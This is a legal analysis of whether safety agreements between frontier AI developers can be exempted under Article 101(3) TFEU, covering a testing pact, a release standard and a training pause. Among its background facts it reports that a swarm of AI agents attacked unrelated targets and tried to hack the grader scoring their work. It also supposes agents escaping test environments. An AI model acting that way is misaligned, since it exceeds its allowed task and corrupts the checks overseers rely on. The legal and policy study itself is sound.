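# Whether reduced catastrophic AI risk counts as an efficiency gain under Article 101(3) TFEU

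## What Article 101 asks of AI companies that agree on safety

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition and makes them void, but it exempts those that meet four conditions. In September 2026 the heads of several of the largest AI developers said publicly that the industry should slow down for the sake of safety. If rivals agree to slow down and their agreement restricts competition in the EU, it is lawful only under the exemption. The first condition concerns the kind of benefit an agreement must bring, and no EU court or competition authority has decided whether a lower chance of an AI catastrophe is such a benefit.

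### The prohibition and the exemption

Article 101(1) prohibits agreements between undertakings, decisions by their associations, and "concerted practices" (coordination that stops short of an agreement) when they may affect trade between member states and have the object or effect of restricting competition in the internal market. An undertaking is any body that carries on an economic activity, whatever its legal form, so being a public benefit corporation or being controlled by a non-profit foundation does not exempt a developer.

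An agreement can fall under Article 101(1) because of either its "object" or its "effect". Some agreements are so harmful by nature that an authority need not prove what they did to the market. Lawyers call these restrictions by object, and price fixing is the standard case. With any other agreement, the authority has to show the effects. Article 101(1) also lists examples, including agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A promise among rivals not to train a large model fits those words rather well.

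Under Article 101(2) a prohibited agreement is "automatically void", so if a developer promises its rivals to hold back an untested model and then launches it anyway, the rivals cannot enforce the promise in court. If a court can separate the unlawful clauses from the rest, only those clauses are void, but in an agreement to wait, the unlawful clause is likely to be the promise to wait itself. The Commission can also fine each company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, and customers can sue for damages in national courts.

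Article 101(3) contains the exemption. An agreement qualifies if:

1. it helps to improve how goods are made or distributed, or to promote "technical or economic progress";
2. consumers get a fair share of the resulting benefit;
3. every restriction in it is indispensable to achieving that benefit;
4. it does not give the parties the possibility of eliminating competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

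An agreement must meet all the conditions. One that averts a real danger still fails if a less restrictive agreement would also have averted it, or if customers get none of the benefit. Lawyers apply the first condition to services as well as goods, so it can cover AI developers even though they mostly sell online access to their models.

The first condition of Article 101(3) uses the word "progress". "Efficiency" appears nowhere in Article 101, but the Commission's guidelines use "efficiency gain" to mean a benefit that satisfies the condition. The difference doesn't matter for a cheaper production process or a faster chip, which is both, but it matters for safety. A model that is less likely to help someone build a biological weapon is a technical advance in the ordinary sense, like a car with better brakes. It is less obviously an efficiency, because that word suggests lower costs or a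 product that the buyer values more, and most of the people the safer model protects never bought it.

The condition has two possible readings. On the narrow reading, only economic efficiencies count, so public safety counts only to the extent that it can be expressed as an economic efficiency. On the broad reading, public-interest benefits that the EU Treaties recognise also count. A developer's lawyer will want to start from the Treaty text, and a sceptical official from the guidelines.

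However, Article 101(1) prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit technical development, while Article 101(3) includes technical progress among the benefits that can justify an exemption. Companies that agree to pause the training of large models limit technical development on purpose. To use the exemption, they would have to argue that the pause promotes technical progress, for instance because it gives research on controlling the models time to catch up. They can make that argument, but it is much harder to make than the same argument for a shared set of safety tests.

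### Who judges the agreement, and who has to prove what

Before 1 May 2004, companies that wanted an exemption notified their agreement to the Commission, which alone could grant one. Regulation 1/2003 abolished that system. Companies now judge for themselves whether their agreement meets the four conditions, and the Commission, a national competition authority or a national court may later disagree. Under Article 2 of the regulation, whoever alleges an infringement must prove that the agreement restricts competition, and a company that claims the exemption must prove that the agreement meets all four conditions.

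AI developers would have to decide whether their safety agreement is lawful when they sign it, without an official answer, and might have to prove that it was lawful years later. If the agreement worked, this could be hard to prove because the catastrophe it was meant to prevent would not have happened.

Constantin (2026) concludes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Europe has no waiver to grant. This is right about individual exemptions but slightly too strong in general, because Article 10 of the regulation lets the Commission declare, on its own initiative and in the public interest, that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement. The Commission did not use this power in the regulation's first two decades. It can also give informal guidance on novel questions, but companies have no right to either a declaration or guidance.

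The European Commission is revising the 2003 regulation, which it says is meant to keep up with changes such as the digitalisation of the economy, and has held a workshop with stakeholders to prepare a draft. MLex's *EU antitrust review to be published by European Commission in Q3 2026* (2025) reports that a Commission presentation to the member states scheduled a proposal for the third quarter of 2026, consultation of the European Parliament for late that year, and agreement among the member states from 2027. In mid-November 2026 the newsroom of the Commission's competition department still listed no adopted proposal. The 2003 rules therefore remain in force, and will for some time even if a proposal comes soon. A new regulation could change procedure, fines and perhaps the ways of getting advance clearance, but not the four conditions, because those are in the Treaty.

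### Catastrophic AI risk, and why developers blame competition for it

Catastrophic AI risk here means the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, societal breakdown or damage on a comparable scale. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets a much lower bar for a "catastrophic risk": a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The EU's AI Act uses the broader concept of "systemic risk", which covers serious harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. Since August 2025, Article 55 of the act has required developers of the most capable models to test for systemic risks, mitigate them and report serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). These duties apply to each company separately and do not oblige rivals to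 agree on anything.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, listed the dangers as loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. The first two can plainly lead to a catastrophe in the sense used here, but economic disruption would have to be extreme to do so. He added that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom" that makes the risks more acute.

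That phrase rests on a familiar collective action problem. Suppose a developer holds a new model back for three months of extra testing. It bears the whole cost in lost sales and perhaps lost market position, while everybody benefits from the lower risk of disaster, including rivals who did not wait. If it expects those rivals to launch regardless, waiting costs it just as much but protects people less. Each company may then release sooner than it would if it were sure the others would also wait, and an agreement gives it that assurance. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage. Safety researchers will find this reassuring, but a competition official may well be concerned, because the fear of losing its advantage is what normally makes a company improve its products.

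Amodei relied on two recent developments as evidence. The first was AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, which he thought could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a persistent botnet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This evidence is much more relevant to whether the danger is real than to whether competition causes it, since a monopolist could have had the same accident.

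Competition may also improve safety, a point developers mention less often when they ask for permission to coordinate. In a follow-up essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called the race to the bottom "very real" but described a "race to the top" that counteracts it. He says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, competition produces some safety as well as eroding it, and anyone claiming the exemption would have to address the possibility that an agreement fixing one common level of caution could remove a reason to go beyond it.

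Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, fully accepted that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but observed that Anthropic was winning the race, had recorded two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A market leader has an interest in everyone slowing down. That interest is a reason for an authority to want evidence from someone other than the parties, although it does not make the argument false and Article 101(3) contains no test of motive.

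### The events of autumn 2026

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, proposed three steps. The first is for independent evaluators to work inside each company with access like an employee's. The second is for developers in democratic countries to coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third is for governments, including authoritarian ones, to coordinate with each other. Anthropic committed only to the first step. On the second, Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that he thought it would help if the US government mediated the talks between companies, and that he said it would at least need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain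 kinds of safety conversations".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day and said his company would match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. On 14 September, Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but said OpenAI did not believe it had to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed on 15 September that the company's joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier.

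In her State of the Union address on 16 September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models because of their disruptive potential. She also promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). The Commission enforces Article 101, so companies may take some comfort from her support for the goal. They should not take much, because a speech does not exempt anyone from Article 101, and national authorities and courts apply it without taking instructions from her.

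Two days later, in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent a nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the companies violated section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against anticompetitive agreements, by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make a paid subscription worth less. They seek treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial.

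As Stan described it, the plaintiffs rely on executives' public statements and press reports, not leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They also argue that the companies showed they knew they were coordinating by asking for a waiver, and showed intent by going ahead without one. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, told the press that AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies governed its safety. According to Fortune, the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption.

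The press had reported no ruling, settlement or dismissal in *Buist* by early December 2026. It is therefore best to treat the case as pending and the allegation that an agreement existed as untested.

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, but on 29 September he met the industry's leaders at the White House and signed an accord with six AI companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". By November Amodei was putting more weight on legislation. He outlined a possible statute with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full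 recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI without a human check), and pacing of the frontier. A statute would avoid much of the competition problem, because obeying a legal duty is not in itself an agreement between companies.

None of this settles the position in the EU. Amodei addressed his request to the US government, and Constantin noted that Amodei's essay did not mention Europe. A US waiver would bind US agencies and perhaps US courts, but not the Commission, a German court or the French competition authority. Article 101 applies to companies based abroad when they carry out their agreement in the EU.

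The law also differs. According to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, US courts weigh the competitive benefits and harms of most agreements but condemn a narrow class without considering the justification, and an agreement between competitors to limit output can fall into that class. In a 1978 case about engineers who had banned competitive bidding, the US Supreme Court also refused to accept public safety as a defence to a restriction of competition. EU law has a written exemption, and in principle even a restriction by object can qualify for it, although few do. A defeat in California would therefore not show that the companies must lose in Brussels, and a victory would not help them much there, particularly if they won because the plaintiffs had failed to prove an agreement.

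### Three sample agreements

"Coordination on safety" can mean anything from sharing a test to shutting down a computing cluster, and Article 101 treats these differently. This section uses three hypothetical agreements that cover most of the range. In each, the same handful of developers, which together supply most of the advanced general-purpose models sold in the EU, sign a written contract.

Under the **testing agreement**, the parties pool their tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or breaking into a well-defended network. They also share incident data. If one company's agent escapes its test environment, that company tells the others how it happened, in enough technical detail for them to check their own systems. Each party still decides alone what to train, when to release it and what to charge, and the contract forbids exchanging launch dates,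 prices or customer information. Of the three, this is the closest to the "safety conversations" for which Amodei wanted a waiver.

Under the **release standard**, the parties agree not to release a model until it passes a common safety test. They write the test and set the pass mark together, and an outside evaluator runs it. A developer whose model fails may fix it and retake the test any number of times. The contract does not limit training, research or prices, but customers may wait longer for a new model than they would without the agreement, and some models may never reach them. Amodei's second step, which includes common safety standards, suggests a similar arrangement.

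Under the **training pause**, the parties stop training models above a set amount of computing power for a fixed time, say six months. This amount is measured by the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The AI Act uses the same measure, and presumes that a model carries systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The parties may still sell their existing models, train smaller ones and do safety research. Anthropic, in a passage that Lawfare quoted, wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The other two agreements do not need these terms. In the sample version, the pause begins on an agreed date and ends automatically, and outside evaluators check each company's use of its computers during the pause.

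The training pause goes beyond anything Amodei has asked for. He wrote in September that pacing does not mean halting model training, and in November that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable". Others have proposed pauses since at least 2023, when an open letter called for one on giant AI experiments.

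## Deciding whether a safety agreement needs the exemption at all

An agreement needs the exemption only if Article 101(1) prohibits it, so a developer's lawyer will first look for reasons the prohibition doesn't apply. The agreement might not restrict competition appreciably, or it might restrict competition in pursuit of a public aim that the EU courts accept as a justification. In either case, the company would not have to prove an efficiency gain or any of the other conditions in Article 101(3).

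### Why the testing agreement may restrict nothing

Unless an agreement restricts competition by object, the authority must compare the market under the agreement with the market as it would have been without it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), known as the 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, require actual or likely appreciable harm to a parameter of competition such as price, output, quality, variety or innovation. An agreement between competitors with a combined market share of 10% or less is normally presumed not to cause such harm. The developers in the sample agreements supply most of the market, so they cannot rely on this threshold, but exceeding it does not create a presumption that their agreements restrict competition.

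The testing agreement still has a good chance of falling outside Article 101(1). It leaves every commercial decision with the individual developer, and customers lose little if two companies use the same test for a dangerous capability. The Commission also accepts that cooperation generally has no restrictive effect if the parties could not have done the work alone, and no developer can collect its rivals' incident reports by itself. The argument that the tests are "basic research", which the Commission regards as generally harmless, is weaker. The term means work done mainly to learn the foundations of phenomena, whereas the tests check a product that is about to go on sale.

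The main danger is that companies will exchange commercially sensitive information. A report about an agent that escaped its test environment could reveal to rivals that an unreleased model exists, roughly how capable it is and how close it is to launch. A competitor may be able to work out an unstated launch date from the date of a final safety test. If the cooperation itself is harmless, the European Commission allows companies to exchange sensitive information when the exchange is objectively necessary for the cooperation and proportionate. That would cover how the agent escaped, but not the company's product plans. Sending the reports through an independent body that removes commercial details would reduce the risk further.

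In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Hua and Belfield examined fourteen forms of cooperation between AI companies under EU law, including information exchange and standard setting. They were similarly optimistic, and thought carefully structured cooperation should not raise serious concerns. They said incident sharing and industry safety benchmarks could benefit every company.

### The release standard

The release standard is harder to classify because it keeps some products off the market. The European Commission says that companies using a research agreement as cover for a cartel may, for example, "prevent or delay the market entry of products". The developers would answer that their agreement is not a cover, because they still compete to meet the standard first: any model that passes may launch at once, and each company decides how fast to repair one that fails. An authority should probably accept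 this if the test measures danger and an outsider runs it. It should be much more suspicious if the parties raise the pass mark whenever one of them is about to gain a lead over the others.

If the standard is not a restriction by object, its effects matter. The nearest official guidance concerns sustainability standards, and the developers could use it only by analogy. The Commission considers such a standard unlikely to harm competition appreciably if, among other things, all interested competitors can help to write it, outsiders need not follow it, and participants may apply a stricter one. Allowing stricter standards would also preserve some of Amodei's "race to the top". But when the participants hold more than 20% of a market, the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. Customers who have to use last year's model for several more months could reasonably say that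 the standard reduces quality. A standard that fails this test is not automatically unlawful, but its actual effects must then be assessed. With nearly the whole market taking part, appreciable delay is likely to count as a restrictive effect.

### Why the training pause looks like a restriction by object

The examples in Article 101(1) include restrictions by effect as well as by object, so a training pause is not automatically a restriction by object because it comes close to the Treaty's example of limiting "technical development". An authority must examine the agreement's content, its aims and its economic and legal context, and must interpret the "object" category strictly.

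The agreement's content is a problem for the developers. They compete largely by training better models, and during the pause they would all give up the most important way of doing so while still earning money from the models they already sell.

The precedents do not help the AI companies much. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2008) considered a plan by Ireland's main beef processors to reduce excess capacity by paying some of them to leave the market. Those who left promised not to process beef on their land for five years and not to compete in Ireland for two. The processors said they were responding to a crisis in their industry, and the Irish High Court had found in their favour. The CJEU held that the plan restricted competition by object, whatever legitimate aims it also had. A six-month pause is shorter and no company leaves the market, but under the beef plan the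 remaining processors at least kept producing.

The Commission's 2021 *Car Emissions* decision is a closer parallel on technology. Five car manufacturers lawfully met to develop parts for a system that cleans diesel exhaust, but they also agreed not to make it work better than the law required. The Commission treated this as a cartel restricting technical development. The carmakers held back a technology that would have protected the public, whereas AI developers would hold back one that might endanger it. That difference matters greatly morally but less at this stage of the legal analysis, because a legitimate aim does not by itself prevent an agreement from having an anticompetitive object.

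The developers can reasonably argue that nobody has experience of a pause meant to prevent a catastrophe. The European Commission accepts that authorities may find a restriction by object on the basis of reliable experience with similar agreements. During the pause, the companies could also keep improving smaller models, cutting prices and competing on safety. However, an authority can instead rely on the agreement's specific characteristics, even without an earlier decision. A restriction by object is therefore the more likely finding.

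Companies may still need the exemption even if they sign nothing. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) compares several versions of a pause under US law. If each company decides for itself to stop, there is little legal risk but also little reason to expect the others to follow. If each signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, which tests the models and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact, but one company's failed test still halts another's work. Felstead argues that commitment, verification and penalties for defection make a pause effective but also prove that an agreement exists. EU law is no more lenient, because a concerted practice requires only that rivals knowingly replace the risks of competition with cooperation and then act on it.

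### *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina*: restricting competition for a public aim

The second way an agreement can fall outside the prohibition comes from the CJEU's *Wouters* (2002). The Dutch Bar had banned its members from entering into full partnership with accountants. The CJEU agreed that this restricted competition, since some clients wanted to buy both services from one firm. But it found no breach of the prohibition, because the Bar could reasonably have thought the ban necessary for the proper practice of law, which requires lawyers to be independent, avoid conflicts of interest and keep their clients' secrets.

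Four years later, in *Meca-Medina*, the CJEU applied the same reasoning to sport. Two long-distance swimmers had tested positive for nandrolone, an anabolic steroid, and challenged the anti-doping rules under which they were suspended. The CJEU held that competition law applied to those rules. But it found that the rules served fair competition and athletes' health, and that the swimmers had not shown that the rules went further than necessary.

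The CJEU's *ROGON GmbH & Co. KG v Deutscher Fußball-Bund eV* (2026) sets out the current test. For an agreement that restricts competition only by effect, a court asks whether:

1. it pursues a legitimate aim in the public interest that is not itself anticompetitive;
2. the restriction is suitable for achieving that aim;
3. no less restrictive measure would achieve it as well;
4. the harm to competition is proportionate to the aim and, in particular, does not eliminate all competition.

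The party that relies on this justification must prove every step. It is still attractive for a safety agreement, because a developer can argue directly that the agreement improves safety, without having to describe a lower risk of disaster as economic progress or show that its customers get a fair share of the benefit.

The justification works only for non-economic aims. In *RRC Sports*, a case about FIFA's rules for football players' agents, the CJEU refused to count purely economic aims such as correcting an imbalance of information between agents and their clients. According to White & Case's *Three football cases before the CJEU*, it did accept minimum ethical standards and the protection of inexperienced players. Public safety would surely be a legitimate aim too. Its non-economic character helps here, although it is an obstacle under the narrow reading of Article 101(3).

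### How *European Superleague* closed this route for restrictions by object

In December 2023 the CJEU decided *European Superleague Company*, which arose from a plan by leading football clubs for a breakaway competition. FIFA and its European counterpart, UEFA, required clubs to get their approval for new competitions and threatened those that took part without it, but had no transparent and objective criteria for granting approval. The CJEU treated those rules as a restriction by object. It held that such a restriction cannot be justified under *Wouters* and *Meca-Medina* and can only be exempted under Article 101(3).

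The December rulings were controversial. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Changing the law without admitting it* (2024) argued that they altered the approach begun in *Wouters*, where the CJEU had said that an agreement could not be assessed in the abstract. Monti (2024), in *The Object Identity*, complained that the case law now contained an "object presumption" and that this raised new problems. The objection applies to a safety agreement because a court must classify the agreement before weighing the reason for it, and if the classification is unfavourable, the court never weighs that reason under Article 101(1).

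The CJEU kept to its position in *FIFA v BZ*, in which the footballer Lassana Diarra challenged rules that made it risky for a club to hire a player who had broken his contract. In October 2024, the CJEU found some of these rules contrary to EU law, as Agence Europe reported in *Certain FIFA rules on transfer of professional football players*. The court considered that restrictions by object harm competition, and so consumers, too much to be justified as proportionate.

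The best precedent for AI developers is the CJEU's judgment in *CD Tondela and Others* of 30 April 2026. In April 2020, after the pandemic had stopped the Portuguese football season, the top-division clubs agreed not to hire any player who ended his contract because of COVID-19. Most second-division clubs joined the next day. The competition authority found a restriction by object, and the clubs appealed. Like the sample training pause, this was a temporary agreement between rivals, made in response to an emergency, to suspend one of the main ways they competed.

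The CJEU held that an agreement between clubs not to hire each other's players is normally a restriction by object, and that a pandemic does not create an exception to Article 101(1). But it also told the Portuguese court to look closely at the circumstances. Without the pact, rich clubs could have hired their opponents' players before the interrupted season resumed, so the pact limited competition for players but also protected competition on the pitch. That aim could help show that the agreement was not harmful enough to be a restriction by object.

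Developers would like to make the same argument about an AI emergency, but the CJEU made this difficult by contrasting the clubs' pro-competitive aim with aims that are "possibly legitimate but neutral from a competition standpoint". Preventing mass death is obviously legitimate, but on its face it is neutral. The developers could say that a catastrophe would also destroy the market, or that the pause lets them compete on safety. This would probably not be enough, because a football club needs other clubs of comparable strength to have anything to sell, whereas an AI developer can sell its model even if all its rivals fall behind.

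The 2023 Horizontal Guidelines are slightly more lenient towards sustainability agreements, since evidence of a genuine sustainability aim may raise reasonable doubt about whether an agreement has an anticompetitive object. The European Commission does not extend this leniency to agreements that disguise a limit on output or innovation, and its guidelines cannot override the CJEU.

The agent cases of July 2026 support the release standard more than the pause. In *RRC Sports*, as White & Case described it, the CJEU found that most of FIFA's rules were not restrictions by object, including a cap on agents' fees that varied with deal size. It left most of the final assessment to the German court. However, the CJEU's press release on the ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-209/23* (2026), singles out a rule that restricted when agents could approach another agent's exclusive client. The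 incumbent agent could renegotiate at any time, which gave him an undue advantage. A release standard that tested new models but exempted equally dangerous ones already on sale might have the same defect, especially if the exempted models belonged to the companies that wrote the test.

### Whether AI developers resemble a bar association or a football federation

The training pause therefore cannot rely on this justification if a court classifies it as a restriction by object, though the release standard in principle can. It is unclear, however, whether any private agreement between technology companies qualifies. The German court that referred *ROGON* observed that earlier cases involved either professional bodies with regulatory powers conferred by law or sports bodies regulating their own affairs. AI developers fit neither group. Nobody has appointed them to regulate AI, and they have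 a direct commercial interest in the rules they would write.

The CJEU has nevertheless widened the route. In *ROGON*, it allowed a federation to use the route for rules that affect outsiders such as agents, and in *RRC Sports* it did not require FIFA to have a public mandate. In *CD Tondela*, the Portuguese authority and the Commission argued that only an association's formal rules should qualify. The CJEU held instead that the form of coordination between an association and its members does not matter. The CJEU's general statement of the test also refers simply to agreements between undertakings.

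Still, an association took part in every one of these cases, if only by endorsing what the clubs had agreed. The CJEU distinguished the clubs' pact from the rules of a federation responsible for a sport, although it did so when discussing the agreement's object, not its justification. AI developers could adopt the release standard through a trade body such as the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. This would bring them closer to the wording of the judgments but would not make them much more like the Dutch Bar. A careful lawyer would plead *Wouters* for the release standard but advise the client not to rely on it alone.

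Necessity would also be difficult to prove. A court would ask whether published test results, or separate commitments by each company, would reduce the risk as much with less harm to competition. The developers would need evidence that companies release unsafe models because they expect their rivals to do so.

### When the law requires the conduct

Companies are not liable under Article 101 for conduct that national law requires of them, or if the legal framework leaves them no room to compete, because they have not made a free choice. The courts interpret this rule narrowly. Developers would not infringe Article 101 by obeying a statute that ordered them all to stop training above a fixed amount of computing power. But if the statute only told them to agree on a suitable limit among themselves, they would still be choosing the limit and could be liable for it.

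National law does not give complete protection even then. In a 2003 case about Italian match manufacturers, the CJEU held that a competition authority must disregard a national law that requires companies to breach Article 101. The authority cannot punish companies for having obeyed that law in the past, but once its decision is final they can no longer use the law as a defence. An EU regulation would be a much safer basis for a pause. The AI Act does not provide that basis, since each developer can meet the Act's duties on its own.

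A safety agreement can breach Article 101 even if a government encouraged it. During the mad cow crisis of 2001, French farming and slaughterhouse federations agreed on minimum prices for cattle with the agriculture minister's encouragement. The European Commission fined them, and the EU court held that the minister's support did not make the agreement lawful. The Commission applies the same principle to companies that regulate themselves at the request of a public authority. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House therefore gives them no immunity from EU competition law.

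A member state could go further and delegate regulatory power to an industry body. The CJEU explained in *ROGON* that rules made under such a power fall outside competition law if the body must act in the general interest and the state keeps effective control. The German football federation in that case had no delegated power, and neither do the AI developers.

### Which agreements must rely on Article 101(3)

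Unless the law requires the training pause, it almost certainly needs the exemption. If the pause is a restriction by object, the developers can raise public safety as a justification only under Article 101(3). The release standard probably needs the exemption too, because it is likely to delay products appreciably and the *Wouters* argument is uncertain. The testing agreement should not need it if the parties keep commercial information out of their reports, though they would be wise to prepare an Article 101(3) argument in case an authority disagrees.

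The agreements that restrict competition most therefore depend most on the meaning of the first condition. If that condition covers only economic efficiencies, developers who want to pause training must show that preventing a disaster has an economic benefit.

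## Stating the benefit under the Commission's guidelines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 81(3) of the Treaty* (the 2004 Guidelines) give the fullest official account of the first condition. Article 101 was then numbered Article 81 and had the same four conditions. The Commission's 2023 Horizontal Guidelines add a chapter on sustainability agreements but refer to the 2004 text for the details of the exemption. Neither document covers the risk of an AI catastrophe, so developers would have to fit their claim into categories that the Commission designed with manufacturing and transport in mind.

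### Whom the 2004 Guidelines bind

The Commission wrote the 2004 Guidelines to explain how it applies the exemption, and promised to follow them. The CJEU has held that the Commission may not depart from its own published guidelines without a good reason, because it might then treat similar companies differently. The Commission hopes national courts and competition authorities will also use its guidelines, but accepts that it cannot bind them and that the EU courts' interpretation of the Treaty prevails over its own.

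A developer whose claim fits the guidelines is therefore in a good position if the Commission investigates, but its position is less certain if a customer sues in Munich. A developer whose claim doesn't fit could still win, because a court may read the first condition more generously. The Commission also rejects a "mechanical application" of the guidelines and wants officials to use them "reasonably and flexibly", which leaves some room for a kind of benefit that nobody had in mind when they were written in 2004.

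### What the companies must show

A benefit must be objective to count. The European Commission does not assess efficiencies from the parties' own point of view, so it is not enough that AI companies sincerely believe they are preventing a disaster. It also ignores savings that come merely from using market power. Companies that fix prices sell less and therefore spend less on production, but they create nothing of value. Similarly, a developer that trains no large model during the six-month training pause saves a great deal on electricity and computing power, but the Commission would not count those savings because they come only from producing less.

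The companies must also support their claim with enough evidence for an official to verify:

1. the nature of the benefit;
2. the link between the agreement and the benefit;
3. how likely the benefit is, and how large;
4. how and when the companies will achieve it.

If the parties have not yet fully carried out the agreement, they must also justify their forecast of when the benefit will start to make a significant difference in the market.

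The link must normally be direct. For example, the Commission considers it too weak when companies claim that an agreement raises their profits, that they will therefore invest more in research, and that consumers will eventually benefit. Defenders of a training pause risk making the same argument by saying that the pause frees engineers and computing power, that the companies will use these for safety research, and that the research will make later models safer. The sample contract allows safety research but does not require any, so the parties could spend the six months on marketing. The link would be much more direct if the contract required each party to use a stated share of the idle computing power for safety research and to publish the results.

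The benefit of a safety agreement is a lower risk of catastrophe, which is a benefit even if the catastrophe would never have happened. The Commission asks for "a sufficient degree of certainty" that an efficiency has arisen or is likely to arise, and a company can in principle be quite certain that it has reduced a small risk. Proving the size of the reduction is harder, because there have been no AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Developers would have to rely on intermediate measurements, such as how often a model helps with a dangerous request, or how quickly a company notices that an agent has left its test environment.

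The Commission divides efficiencies into two kinds. Cost efficiencies let companies produce the same thing more cheaply, for example by inventing a new production method or by filling lorries that used to travel half empty. Qualitative efficiencies give customers something new or better. Companies must calculate or estimate a cost saving as accurately as they reasonably can, and explain their method. For a qualitative efficiency, they must explain in detail what it is and why it is "an objective economic benefit". The Commission accepts that qualitative efficiencies are difficult to value precisely.

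The Commission's most helpful example for AI developers is a joint venture between two companies to develop a tyre made of separate cells, so that a puncture in one cell does not make the whole tyre collapse. The tyre is safer, and the driver doesn't need to carry a spare. The Commission treats both as objective benefits under the first condition, so safety can be an efficiency even on a strictly economic approach. However, the safety in this example is a feature of a product that the companies created together and that drivers would pay for.

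### The narrow reading

Paragraph 42 of the 2004 Guidelines is the main basis for the narrow reading. There, the Commission accepts that goals from other parts of the Treaty can count, but only "to the extent that they can be subsumed under the four conditions". Public security, health and the environment are therefore not additional grounds for an exemption. The four conditions are also exhaustive, so an authority cannot add a fifth, such as government approval of a safety agreement.

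The word "subsumed" in paragraph 42 does not by itself rule out the broad reading. A supporter of that reading could argue that preventing a catastrophe is already "technical progress", without any translation into economic terms. Other passages make that argument difficult. The Commission writes that the categories in the first condition cover "all objective economic efficiencies", and it describes efficiencies as ways of creating value by making a product more cheaply, improving it or inventing a new one. On the narrow reading, therefore, safety counts when it makes a product cheaper or better, but not merely because it is good for the public.

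Paragraph 43 adds a second limit, which is that the Commission assesses benefits market by market. A gain for people in one market cannot normally make up for a loss to customers in another, unless the two markets are related and the customers who lose are substantially the same people as those who gain. Suppose a safety agreement prevents an AI agent from shutting down a regional power grid. Many of the people it protects never use AI, and their benefit doesn't count. The developers' own customers also keep their electricity, but that benefit counts only if electricity and AI models are related markets, which is doubtful.

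The developers will almost certainly fail if they argue that their agreement makes competition fair by ensuring that no company loses business for being careful. The Commission calls this kind of justification "by nature unfounded" and regards fair conditions of competition as a matter for legislators, not for companies to regulate themselves. A race to the bottom may explain why an agreement is necessary, which is relevant to the third condition, but the developers should not present ending it as the benefit.

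### Restating a lower risk of catastrophe as an efficiency

The simplest claim is that the testing agreement saves money, and developers could prove much of the saving with invoices. Testing whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen requires biologists, secure premises and a lot of preparation, and designing the test costs about the same whether one developer uses it or five. The European Commission recognises this kind of saving, since companies often have to invest in indivisible blocks that none of them can fully use alone. It also recognises that people get better at a task by repeating it, so evaluators who have tested every company's models may find faults faster.

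However, the saving has little to do with reducing catastrophic risk. It would be just as large if the tests were useless, and it would disappear if the companies spent the money on more testing, as a safety researcher would want. Customers might not benefit from it either, because the Commission thinks companies are less likely to pass on a saving in fixed costs, such as the cost of designing a test, than a saving on each unit they sell.

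Faster safety research fits the words "technical progress" better. The Commission accepts benefits that companies could have achieved without the agreement "only with substantial delay or at higher cost", and shared incident reports could well produce such benefits. If one company's agent escapes by a route that four others have not closed, those four can close it at once instead of waiting for accidents of their own. The companies can use the dates of the reports and repairs to document the time saved. But an authority that treats this as an ordinary efficiency will ask how much sooner customers get a better product, not how many people would have died in the meantime. The argument is also weaker for the training pause, because its parties would slow one kind of technical progress to speed up another.

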